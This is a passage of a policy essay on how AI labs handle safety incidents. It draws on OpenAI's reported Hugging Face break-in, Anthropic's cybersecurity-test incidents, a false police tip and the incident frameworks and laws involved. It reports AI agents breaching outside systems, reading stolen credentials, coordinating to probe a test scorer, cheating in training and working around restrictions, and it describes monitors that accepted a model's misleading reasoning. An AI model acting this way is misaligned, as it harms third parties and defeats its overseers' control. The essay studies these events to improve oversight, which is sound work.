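Someone not involved in the repair could have raised those questions, and had more than a day to do so. But OpenAI would have had to form a forward-looking cell on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend for what began as a broken package service, and few labs would do that.

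Stress explains the earlier episodes less well. OpenAI describes no emergency in late May, or on 27 June before the alert. The June responders had also correctly identified the message board and the test it came from, but they judged that the run could continue. Their decision is closer to NASA managers coming to see foam strikes as routine than to a crew overlooking one fault because it is busy with another.

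The handling of the June finding supports the second explanation, poor information-sharing. Eight days after responders identified the board, the leaders of the next response did not know it existed. A cell reporting to the chief executive would not have known either, unless somebody sent it the June findings or it could search earlier alerts. With those findings, it would have had a strong case for delaying the restart, because agents from the same test had now misused the same service twice.

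Both explanations can be true, because leaders in a hurry are less likely to look up an old alert. Separating them would require knowing what the July leaders would have done if they had seen the June findings. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique of the technical report, criticizes it for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning, which is the most important omission here. On the published facts, missing reports look like the larger problem, since two of the three missed chances came before anyone had declared an incident.

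A simpler explanation is that staff had no clear rule for stopping. A preset rule to stop tests whenever a model reaches an outside system could have halted a run in late May without anyone foreseeing an attack on another company. It would also have stopped some harmless runs. Without a count of similar alerts from those weeks, outsiders can't tell whether the rule would have disrupted an afternoon of OpenAI's testing or most of its schedule.

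### The company-wide response

Once OpenAI understood the scale of the incident, it began what it calls a "whole-of-company response". Teams from different functions reported regularly to the executives, with help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment (the work of making models behave as intended). Of the four designs, this response is closest to "all hands".

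The Safety Advisory Group (an internal group of safety leaders) and the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the investigation and the repairs. Both existed before the incident, and neither had to contain it.

The response also affected training within days. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the work it could find that used models from the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model itself. On 29 July, it found one more version still running.

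Later pauses covered models that had not been involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had restarted other research one workload at a time, at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

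Stopping everything during an incident can also stop safety research, which needs the same models and computers. To avoid this, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. This protects long-range work without a separate team, and a lab could write the same priority into its response plan in advance.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its safety framework already set out the required response. The company expanded testing, slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, it announced that it would change the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

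Astra is the best evidence from 2026 for a standing strategy team with preset rules. The company recognised a second problem and slowed a valuable product less than three weeks after a public disclosure, even though many of its experts were busy. The first incident may have helped, however, because executives who had just seen their models break into another company would take a warning about Astra more seriously than they might have in June.

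### From a security problem to an alignment problem

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first described the events as "an unprecedented cyber incident". The disclosure mentioned a need for better alignment, but most of its immediate measures concerned security. By 26 August, the company was calling the models' behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot".

The new description led to different work, because closing the route that agents used does not explain why they looked for one. Explaining that meant examining the training and the test. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. It also found that some kinds of cheating had become more common over a training run that contributed to the research model.

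OpenAI first said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already found a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would check how they had got them.

These three investigators were the closest thing to a forward-looking cell in the incident. They had no containment duties, read raw evidence, and started work at OpenAI on 29 July, while the company was still investigating. Their visit also had some of the expected drawbacks. They needed time from OpenAI's staff during what they call an unusually busy period. They had planned to spend two days there but took six, partly because OpenAI had to supply a more complete set of records. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage future disclosures affected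 some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Their task was narrower than a cell's. They answered questions about what the agents had done, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but nobody asked them which training run to postpone.

Weick worried that a public explanation hardens into an assumption. OpenAI's case is mildly reassuring, because the company revised its explanation in a little over five weeks. It had promised a full report and invited outsiders in, which probably made revision easier. It also had less to lose by then, because the most embarrassing fact was already public.

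### New rules for stopping and restarting

In section IX.D of the technical report, OpenAI sets out changes to its incident response. Agents' behaviour, it writes, does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it may take specialists from several teams. The company is therefore adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol has four parts:

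1. Levels of severity that determine when staff must escalate. Triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
2. A procedure for passing on reports from automatic monitors and from employees.
3. A clearer list of the teams that must take part in each response.
4. Clear authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

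Each part addresses something that went wrong. Under the first part, the message board alone should have been enough to justify an escalation in May or June. The fourth matters most for 7 July, when the tests resumed. A restart is also a natural time to take a longer view, because the urgent harm has stopped and somebody is about to accept a new risk. OpenAI could require that someone other than the incident commander approve the restart, and that this person read every earlier alert about the same system.

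None of the four parts assigns anyone to work out later consequences during an incident. OpenAI evidently thinks its main problem was escalation and authority, and its own timeline gives it good reason to think so.

In June, on-call staff let the run continue because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. OpenAI now runs automatic monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

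On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders did not begin stopping ExploitGym until 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's systems. A 30-minute limit on that alert would have stopped the runs more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, but the alert came from a different kind of monitor, so the new rule might not have covered it.

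OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible but a little flattering, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it acts, which was the problem in June.

### Anthropic's second look

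OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, another frontier developer, to check its own tests. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and found three incidents the next day. Models had broken into real organisations' systems because a testing partner's environment had an internet connection that neither company knew about. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

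Anthropic responded quickly but later withdrew its first explanation. In its July account, it called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, arguing that the models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In a separate alignment assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. It wrote that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

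The September team tested the belief by rerunning the model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original record and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise with a similar fault, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitors would have missed the original incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

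Containment did not depend on the deeper investigation. According to Anthropic, cutting the internet connection would have prevented all the incidents. A lab that stopped there would have had a working fix but misunderstood its model, and might have relied on monitors that the model could mislead. This is good evidence for continuing to investigate after containment, but weaker evidence for doing so during containment, since Anthropic did much of the deeper work afterwards and still got a useful answer. The delay becomes serious if a lab has to decide on its next model in the meantime.

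An earlier effort at Anthropic suggests that a developer can plan ahead and still miss a lot. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in April, months before Anthropic knew of any break-in, the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off training. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and by early summer most had. Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for problems.

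Advocates of long-range safety work want labs to do this, and the company did it with far more people than any cell would have. But it overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners, and the incidents occurred during tests. Some had already happened by April. A separate team of three might have noticed the gap, but there is no particular reason to think it would have.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. This and the June decision at OpenAI suggest that labs fail to act on some warnings even after a person has reviewed them. Adding another review team will help only if it uses a different standard.

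### The police tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

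The 81-day delay is not directly comparable with the three days Anthropic took to contact organisations in July, because the 81 days are counted from the event and the three days from discovery. Measured from the event, other cases took longer. Anthropic did not find one January incident until August, because a gap in its first search had hidden it. It noticed the gap while gathering records for METR, before the outside review had begun.

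In October, Anthropic disclosed the tip and other unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies, and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Southern (2026) reported the change in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task.

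Each time Anthropic halted work, it halted the activity that had just caused concern. It stopped cybersecurity tests in July, paused higher-risk training tasks over the following weeks, and dealt with live web access more broadly in October. If one person had been free in July to ask which other tests could reach real websites, the October decision might have come two months earlier. That would not have prevented the tip, which the model had already sent, but the police might have heard about it in the summer.

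One argument for going step by step is that live websites make tests realistic, and a total ban in July would have interrupted work that had shown no sign of trouble. Anthropic also had more serious cases to deal with, such as stolen credentials. A form in a spam folder is minor by comparison, although it matters to the police and the victim's family.

### Too many cases for a small team

In 2026, labs searched enormous records for emergencies that had already happened, whereas a forward-looking cell assumes that emergencies are rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs. The second covered about 481 million transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe.

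There was one incident for every 2.3 million of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each transcript would need about 77 working years. If Claude had passed one in 200 to human reviewers, a team of three spending ten minutes on each of the 46,000 cases would have needed more than a year.

A single incident can also be too large for a small team to read in full. During the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take over 190 hours, slightly more than three people can work in six ten-hour days. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

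A cell can't filter the lab's warnings itself, but it could check a random sample of the ones that staff or monitors dismiss. If one dismissal in 100 is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one mistake. Three people could read the sample in about two days, at ten minutes per warning. They would catch a habitual mistake, such as closing every alert that turns out to come from a test, but would almost certainly miss a single disastrous case among millions.

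The number of incidents also makes it hard to decide when to open and close a cell. Anthropic found its three incidents on 24 July. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported another, involving Mythos 5 in the institute's own tests. The January case surfaced later in August, and the October disclosures followed. OpenAI had the Hugging Face incident, then Astra, and in September it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by models. A lab that opened a two-week cell for every event would keep reopening it, and its members would have to relearn the background each time.

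Separate cells could also miss what the incidents have in common. Both companies eventually named persistence as a problem, meaning that their models kept trying after a task had become impossible or forbidden. This pattern links incidents as different as one involving a police form and an attack on Hugging Face. A permanent team that sees minor cases is more likely to notice such a pattern than a group that meets only for serious ones. The team could then call in extra people when a model does something new, and leave familiar workarounds to the ordinary process.

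### Long-range proposals kept coming

In August and September 2026, while handling emergencies, OpenAI and Anthropic both argued publicly for controlling the pace of AI development, which suggests that the emergencies did not crowd out long-range thinking. In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "a good time to slow down", in remarks quoted on the blog thezvi. On 31 August Anthropic reported that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. Its September assessment supported a coordinated and verifiable slowdown to give safety research time to keep up.

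Anthropic wrote in its August post that a single company can put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, but that slowing the whole field takes coordination between government and industry that others can verify. Both companies had put safety first with their pauses. Any agreement to slow the field would need to cover reinforcement learning, because both companies had found cheating in it and Anthropic had linked faulty training tasks to misaligned behaviour.

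These statements are evidence against the strongest version of the worry about neglect. Within six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, both companies were discussing how fast to develop future models and linking that discussion to the summer's incidents. The incidents may even have made that discussion more likely. OpenAI's August decision to put its largest training run on hold is stronger evidence, because it delayed something the company wanted.

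But proposals from executives reveal little about the few specialists an incident commander would want. A company with thousands of employees can publish a plan for the whole industry while its two best experts on a model's reasoning spend a month reading logs. OpenAI's statement on pacing came four weeks after its disclosure, and Anthropic's post followed 13 days later, so neither shows who was thinking about next year's models in the last week of July. Outsiders also can't see what work went undone in those weeks.

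Labs could provide better evidence by recording which safety projects lost staff to an incident, for how long, and which decisions came due while they were away. Anthropic has already published some of this for its spring security effort, including how many product engineers it moved and that it set strict conditions for their return. The same record for July and August would show whether the response interrupted long-range safety work or mostly delayed new products.

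## What company plans, exercises and laws provide for

Outsiders can look up who at OpenAI or Anthropic was supposed to be thinking about next year's models in the last week of July, though they can't see who actually was. Labs publish safety frameworks, which California and the EU now require. These documents cover in detail who tests a model and who approves its release, but have much less on who thinks about longer-term safety during an incident.

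### One group for the emergency and the long term

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works on both incident response and long-range safety strategy. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the group gives advice and the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, the company can ask the group to handle a report urgently, and the group's chair works with the leadership on the immediate response. The group also recommends longer-term changes and investments that upcoming models will need. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

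Giving one group both emergency response and long-term recommendations means the people handling an emergency know which model comes next. But OpenAI's framework has no rule for dividing the group when both jobs are urgent, and the chair, who makes the final decisions, will be the member most in demand. In the Welsh exercises, senior officials who had to decide on an evacuation gave little attention to alternatives. OpenAI could avoid the same problem with a small amendment that assigns the fast track to the chair and has a named deputy continue the long-term recommendations and stay out of the emergency meetings.

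The group is also easy to bypass, because the leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without them. OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". That is sensible when a decision is urgent, but it leaves the group's long-term advice with little more force than a cell's memo.

A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), covers incidents more directly. OpenAI published it on 28 May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements. It describes the incident response plan to which the company later added its misalignment protocol. Warnings can come from monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether an event counts as an incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams, which contain it and investigate its cause, scope and impact. "Once the investigation has been completed", OpenAI turns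 to longer-term solutions, and it may hold a retrospective if needed. Neither framework names anyone to consider later consequences before the investigation ends.

Taken literally, that order would have postponed long-term fixes for 38 days after the Hugging Face incident, from the alert on 19 July to the report on 26 August. In practice, OpenAI stopped training the research model within a week, sooner than its plan called for, but whether to stop was already an obvious question. The order matters more for questions nobody has raised yet, because an employee who hasn't asked what the incident means for the next model is still on schedule under the plan.

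Under the governance framework, OpenAI records why it accepts a model's remaining risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. On the first day of an incident, someone looking ahead rather than working on the response could review those conditions for every current model in an afternoon.

### A rewrite that came too late

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the framework's highest capability level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was still preparing the new version and acknowledged that the original, written largely in December 2023, was out of date for systems that can hack autonomously. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical level under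 the existing framework.

In this documented case, long-range safety work was not ready when it was needed. The summer's emergency explains little of the delay, because OpenAI had about 15 months between the April 2025 version and the July alert. March's account of organisations, in which work with distant results loses out to work with quick ones, fits the case better than tunnel vision does. A fixed date for the rewrite might have helped, but a cell that meets only during incidents would not have helped.

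The missing rules also left room for disagreement about how to classify the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the model appeared to have met the Critical criteria. OpenAI evidently disagreed, since it called Astra the first model at that level. The classification matters even for a model that nobody plans to sell, because Critical models need safeguards during development as well as before release. A lab may have to classify a model while the people who advise on that decision are also reviewing the emergency.

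OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines also cover the investigation of misalignment incidents. If OpenAI enforces this, someone will have to explain why training should be allowed to continue, even when the response team is busy. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

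OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the workloads it covers, eWeek reports. The three salaries for a cell are trivial by comparison, so the serious objection to having one is still the shortage of experts.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the scores

Anthropic assigns part of this work to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its 2024 policy, that officer and the chief executive together decided whether safeguards were good enough for a model. Under Google DeepMind's early 2025 framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability went to internal councils for approval. Both arrangements are for decisions that take weeks, and the councils' role of approving plans does not include directing the response to an incident.

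All three labs use capability thresholds to decide when to act. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits them with clear internal triggers, named decision bodies and firm commitments to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. However, each trigger covers only one hazard. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of the lab but fails to improve itself, leaving it unclear how dangerous the model is. No threshold covers that situation, and someone would have to work out during the incident what it means for the next model.

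In December 2024, Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the three companies' policies contained no clear, detailed plan for incidents after release. Anthropic had promised to develop procedures for cases such as severe jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards, but gave no further details. The criticism is partly out of date for OpenAI, which now describes a response plan, though only in outline.

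*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides the most detailed scoring, rating 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

| What the assessors looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk governance as a whole | Median 20 percent; a company that adopted every peer's best practice would score 75 |
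| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75 percent; G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25; the rest zero |
| A role for internal audit | Seven of the 12 companies scored zero |
| A process for finding previously unknown risks | Most companies scored near zero |

The assessors also found it unclear who makes the final decision on major steps, such as pausing development, or who can veto them. In an emergency, this could delay the response by hours. The near-zero scores on unknown risks are just as relevant to a capability surprise.

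The scores rate what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Anthropic ranked first but still overlooked tests run by outside partners. Still, governance had the largest gap between the median and the best practice among peers, which suggests labs could improve their governance by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

METR (2025) offers a template for a safety framework, with headings for incident readiness, responsibilities and resources. One sentence under the incident readiness heading would be enough to name who follows later consequences during an incident and who stands in when that employee is ill.

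### Teams that a lab can dissolve

A standing strategy team protects long-range work only as long as the company keeps the team. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, as the blog inkeybit recounts, and OpenAI disbanded the team. In February 2026 the company reportedly disbanded another team, Mission Alignment.

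No acute incident seems to have caused either decision. Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. Ordinary reorganisations may therefore threaten long-range teams more than emergencies do, and a plan that relies on "the strategy team" can name a team that no longer exists by the next incident. A lab could guard against this by assigning each duty to an executive position as well as a team, and by checking the list of names every quarter.

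OpenAI still has a team with a long-range brief. Its summary of its safety commitments (OpenAI, 2025) describes a preparedness team that works on "identifying, forecasting and quantifying" dangerous capabilities. At the end of that year the company advertised for a head of preparedness, who would both anticipate harms and run the Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Responding to an emergency like Astra's requires the person who runs the framework. If the head of preparedness spends August deciding what the framework requires for one model, someone else has to keep forecasting the dangerous capabilities of the next one.

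According to the same OpenAI summary, staff who deal with misuse of released models pass what they learn to the safety research teams, a link that a standing team needs. In September, OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

### Rehearsing the day after

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, made the company's preparedness team responsible for safety drills. The 2025 version gave drills a lower priority because the company preferred to attack and assess its own safeguards continuously. Both are useful, since attacks test whether safeguards hold and drills test whether people pass on the warnings they receive. The leaders of OpenAI's response on 5 July did not know what colleagues had noticed in May. A drill with an old alert hidden in the files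 might have exposed that failure to pass on information beforehand.

OpenAI still runs some exercises. A spokesperson told Curi (2026) that teams work through a range of scenarios, which the company does not treat as inevitable. Most of Curi's report, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on 9 October, describes senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies privately preparing for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Their plans focus on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

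These exercises look further beyond the incident than most response plans do. But they rehearse what politicians may do to the companies, and a lab could complete one without anyone asking whether to change the next model. Curi relied on what insiders chose to describe, so the labs may also hold technical exercises that nobody mentioned. The political planning is still worthwhile, because a law passed in the weeks after a disaster could govern the industry for years.

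A lab could add the missing question about its next model to an exercise it already runs. Three hours into the exercise, the organisers would tell the person playing the head of research that the next model will finish training on Friday. Observers would then record who raises this with the chief executive, how long it takes and whether anyone makes a decision. Many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, which is a good reason to run this version of the exercise soon.

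### What the reporting laws require

Reporting laws set some of the firmest deadlines a lab faces in the first days of an incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares several of these laws with Chinese rules.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Shortest deadline | Longer deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days for other critical safety incidents |
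| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, for safety incidents | |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties for the most capable general models since August 2025 | 2 days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 for other harms |

The EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show another way that it complies with the Act. In the United States, a December 2025 presidential order challenged state AI laws, though Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding those laws generally takes an act of Congress.

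Laws and company plans cover models used only inside a lab unevenly. California's requirement to publish a framework extends to internal use, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. Developers there must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use. The EU duties apply to models that a company places on the market, so it is less clear whether they cover a research model never meant for release. OpenAI applies its governance framework to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The Hugging Face break-in involved an internal model of this kind. California's 24-hour rule would probably not have applied, because the break-in put nobody's life at risk.

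### Do short deadlines narrow attention?

Nobody appears to have measured whether reporting deadlines draw a lab's attention away from later problems, but the timetable suggests they could. Suppose a model disables hospital systems in California, New York and Germany, the lab discovers this at nine on a Monday morning, and all three laws are in force. California needs a report by Tuesday morning, the EU by Wednesday and New York by Thursday. If each report takes a model expert six hours, the lab loses 18 hours of scarce expert time in the half-week when everyone needs it. A common form that all three authorities accept would save most of that time.

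A quick report to a regulator, like a press statement, can also make it harder for a lab to revise its first explanation of an incident. The EU code makes correction easier because reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. Other legislators could copy this rule and limit the first report to what the lab has observed.

Deadlines also help by making someone establish the basic facts early and by bringing in outsiders who may ask different questions. They could protect long-range work as well. The EU code provides for a final report within 60 days of the end of a serious incident. If that report had to state which decisions about future models the company had reconsidered, and who had reconsidered them, the company would need someone to do that work before the deadline.

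The code already requires some forecasting. Companies must define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might build a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. A capability surprise is evidence that the estimate was wrong. Revising it within a week would be a clear first task for a forward-looking cell, and the regulator could check the result.

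### Which regulators could look ahead

A regulator's cell could ask every company whether its models have the same problem, which a lab's cell can't do. In July, Anthropic searched its own tests because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in publicly. A regulator could have asked all the labs on the day it learned of the break-in, without waiting for an announcement.

The EU's AI Office has the broadest powers among the likely hosts. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53 and has long managed emergencies, but it would have to hire or borrow people who understand AI models. New York is setting up an office within its financial regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical skill, as it showed when it found an incident in its own tests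 of Mythos 5. But its access to models depends largely on agreements with the labs, so it may hesitate to press them during a crisis.

Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response in addition to their research. It also wants governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance. Governments could then, for example, request data quickly or restrict a system temporarily, with courts and transparency rules as a check. Allied countries would share rapid-response teams of technical experts.

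The rapid-response teams in the Chatham House plan would advise and also take part in operations, including diagnosing the threat and limiting its spread. This is a weakness for long-range work, because if an institute has ten people who understand frontier models and all ten join the team, its research stops until the emergency ends. Swedish inspectors in Kristianstad saw the same risk in a duty officer who had to keep track of the overall situation and also help with urgent calls. A government that follows the plan should therefore keep two or three specialists off the operational list.

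Regulators can also act without a cell of their own by giving each lab an order like the one Kristianstad received. This would suit a regulator with few technical staff, which can judge from the lab's rota and an exercise whether somebody is really free to follow later consequences.

### Proposals for AI incident response

Gekker and colleagues ranked AI security projects with the help of more than 20 experts. Playbooks for incident response came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

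Several proposals describe what such plans should contain, and none of them makes a separate forward-looking team central to its design.

| Proposal | Main idea | Where long-range thinking comes in |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023 | Plans for correcting or withdrawing a released model | Before the incident and after it |
| RAND papers on loss of control, 2025 | Readiness and coordination among organisations | Preparation |
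| Gruetzemacher, 2026 | Containment matched to the type of threat | Resilience beforehand, and the choice of how to recover |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Capability thresholds as part of China's emergency system | Prevention and early warning |
| Mengesha, 2026 | A registry of response plans | Scenarios filed in advance |
| METR, 2026 | Independent investigation of root causes | During and after the response |

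*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the earliest plan discussed here, covers what to do if a dangerous model gets past the checks before release. Tech Policy Press summarises its four stages as preparing, monitoring, carrying out the response, and recovering. Teams imagine threats and set triggers in the first stage, and they record lessons in the last. In between, they choose from tools that range from blocking a few users to shutting the model down. The plan gives an incident team a lot to do, and anyone on it who also worked on long-range strategy would have to find the time.

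Gruetzemacher describes two of RAND's 2025 papers as frameworks for preparing institutions for a loss of control, one of them focused on coordination between the organisations involved. Gruetzemacher's own plan calls for judging recovery from an emergency by whether it keeps humanity's future options open as well as by its speed. At a lab, the commander could ask before each major fix what it will make impossible later. Deleting a misbehaving model, for example, removes a danger but also the best chance of finding out why it misbehaved.

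China's emergency law divides the work into four stages. Authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, and then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings. The third stage is the response itself, including any rescue work, and the fourth is rebuilding afterwards. Official guidelines of September 2025 apply these stages to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, providers should assess their own response after the emergency. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require safety frameworks as part of the first two stages, which they compare to requiring fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. That emphasis is reasonable, but the third stage, which may last for months, has no long-range task of its own. The Dutch government had difficulty in 2020 when it handled acute and long-term problems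 one after the other.

Mengesha's proposal comes closest to a standing team with preset rules, though it would span a whole industry. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, stating how they would respond to a given scenario, what would trigger the response and which resources they would commit. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act on its own trigger. A regulator could use the filings to find out, before any emergency, which companies had assigned people to plan ahead. Mengesha expects resistance, because firm triggers limit what managers can do under competitive pressure, and triggers that go off too often lose credibility.

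METR's call for root-cause investigations comes closest to a forward-looking cell. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal in which companies would log every incident where an agent acts against its developer's or user's intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review the investigations. They would ask which training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. To find out, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data.

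Two of those questions bear directly on the next model. The investigators would have no part in containment and would work for weeks or months, long after responders had finished. But besides explaining what happened, as an investigator does, a cell has to know that a release is due in nine days and brief the chief executive before then. METR suggests a narrower first inquiry that could publish basic facts sooner. A lab could also ask for an early, short list of the coming decisions that the findings might change.

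OpenAI already has some of the people for this. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot includes a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees and a procedure for settling disputes. These assessors could start on the first day of an incident without the delay over records that slowed the outside investigators in July. To serve as a cell, they would also need the release calendar, a direct line to the chief executive and an agreement that nobody will reassign them to containment.
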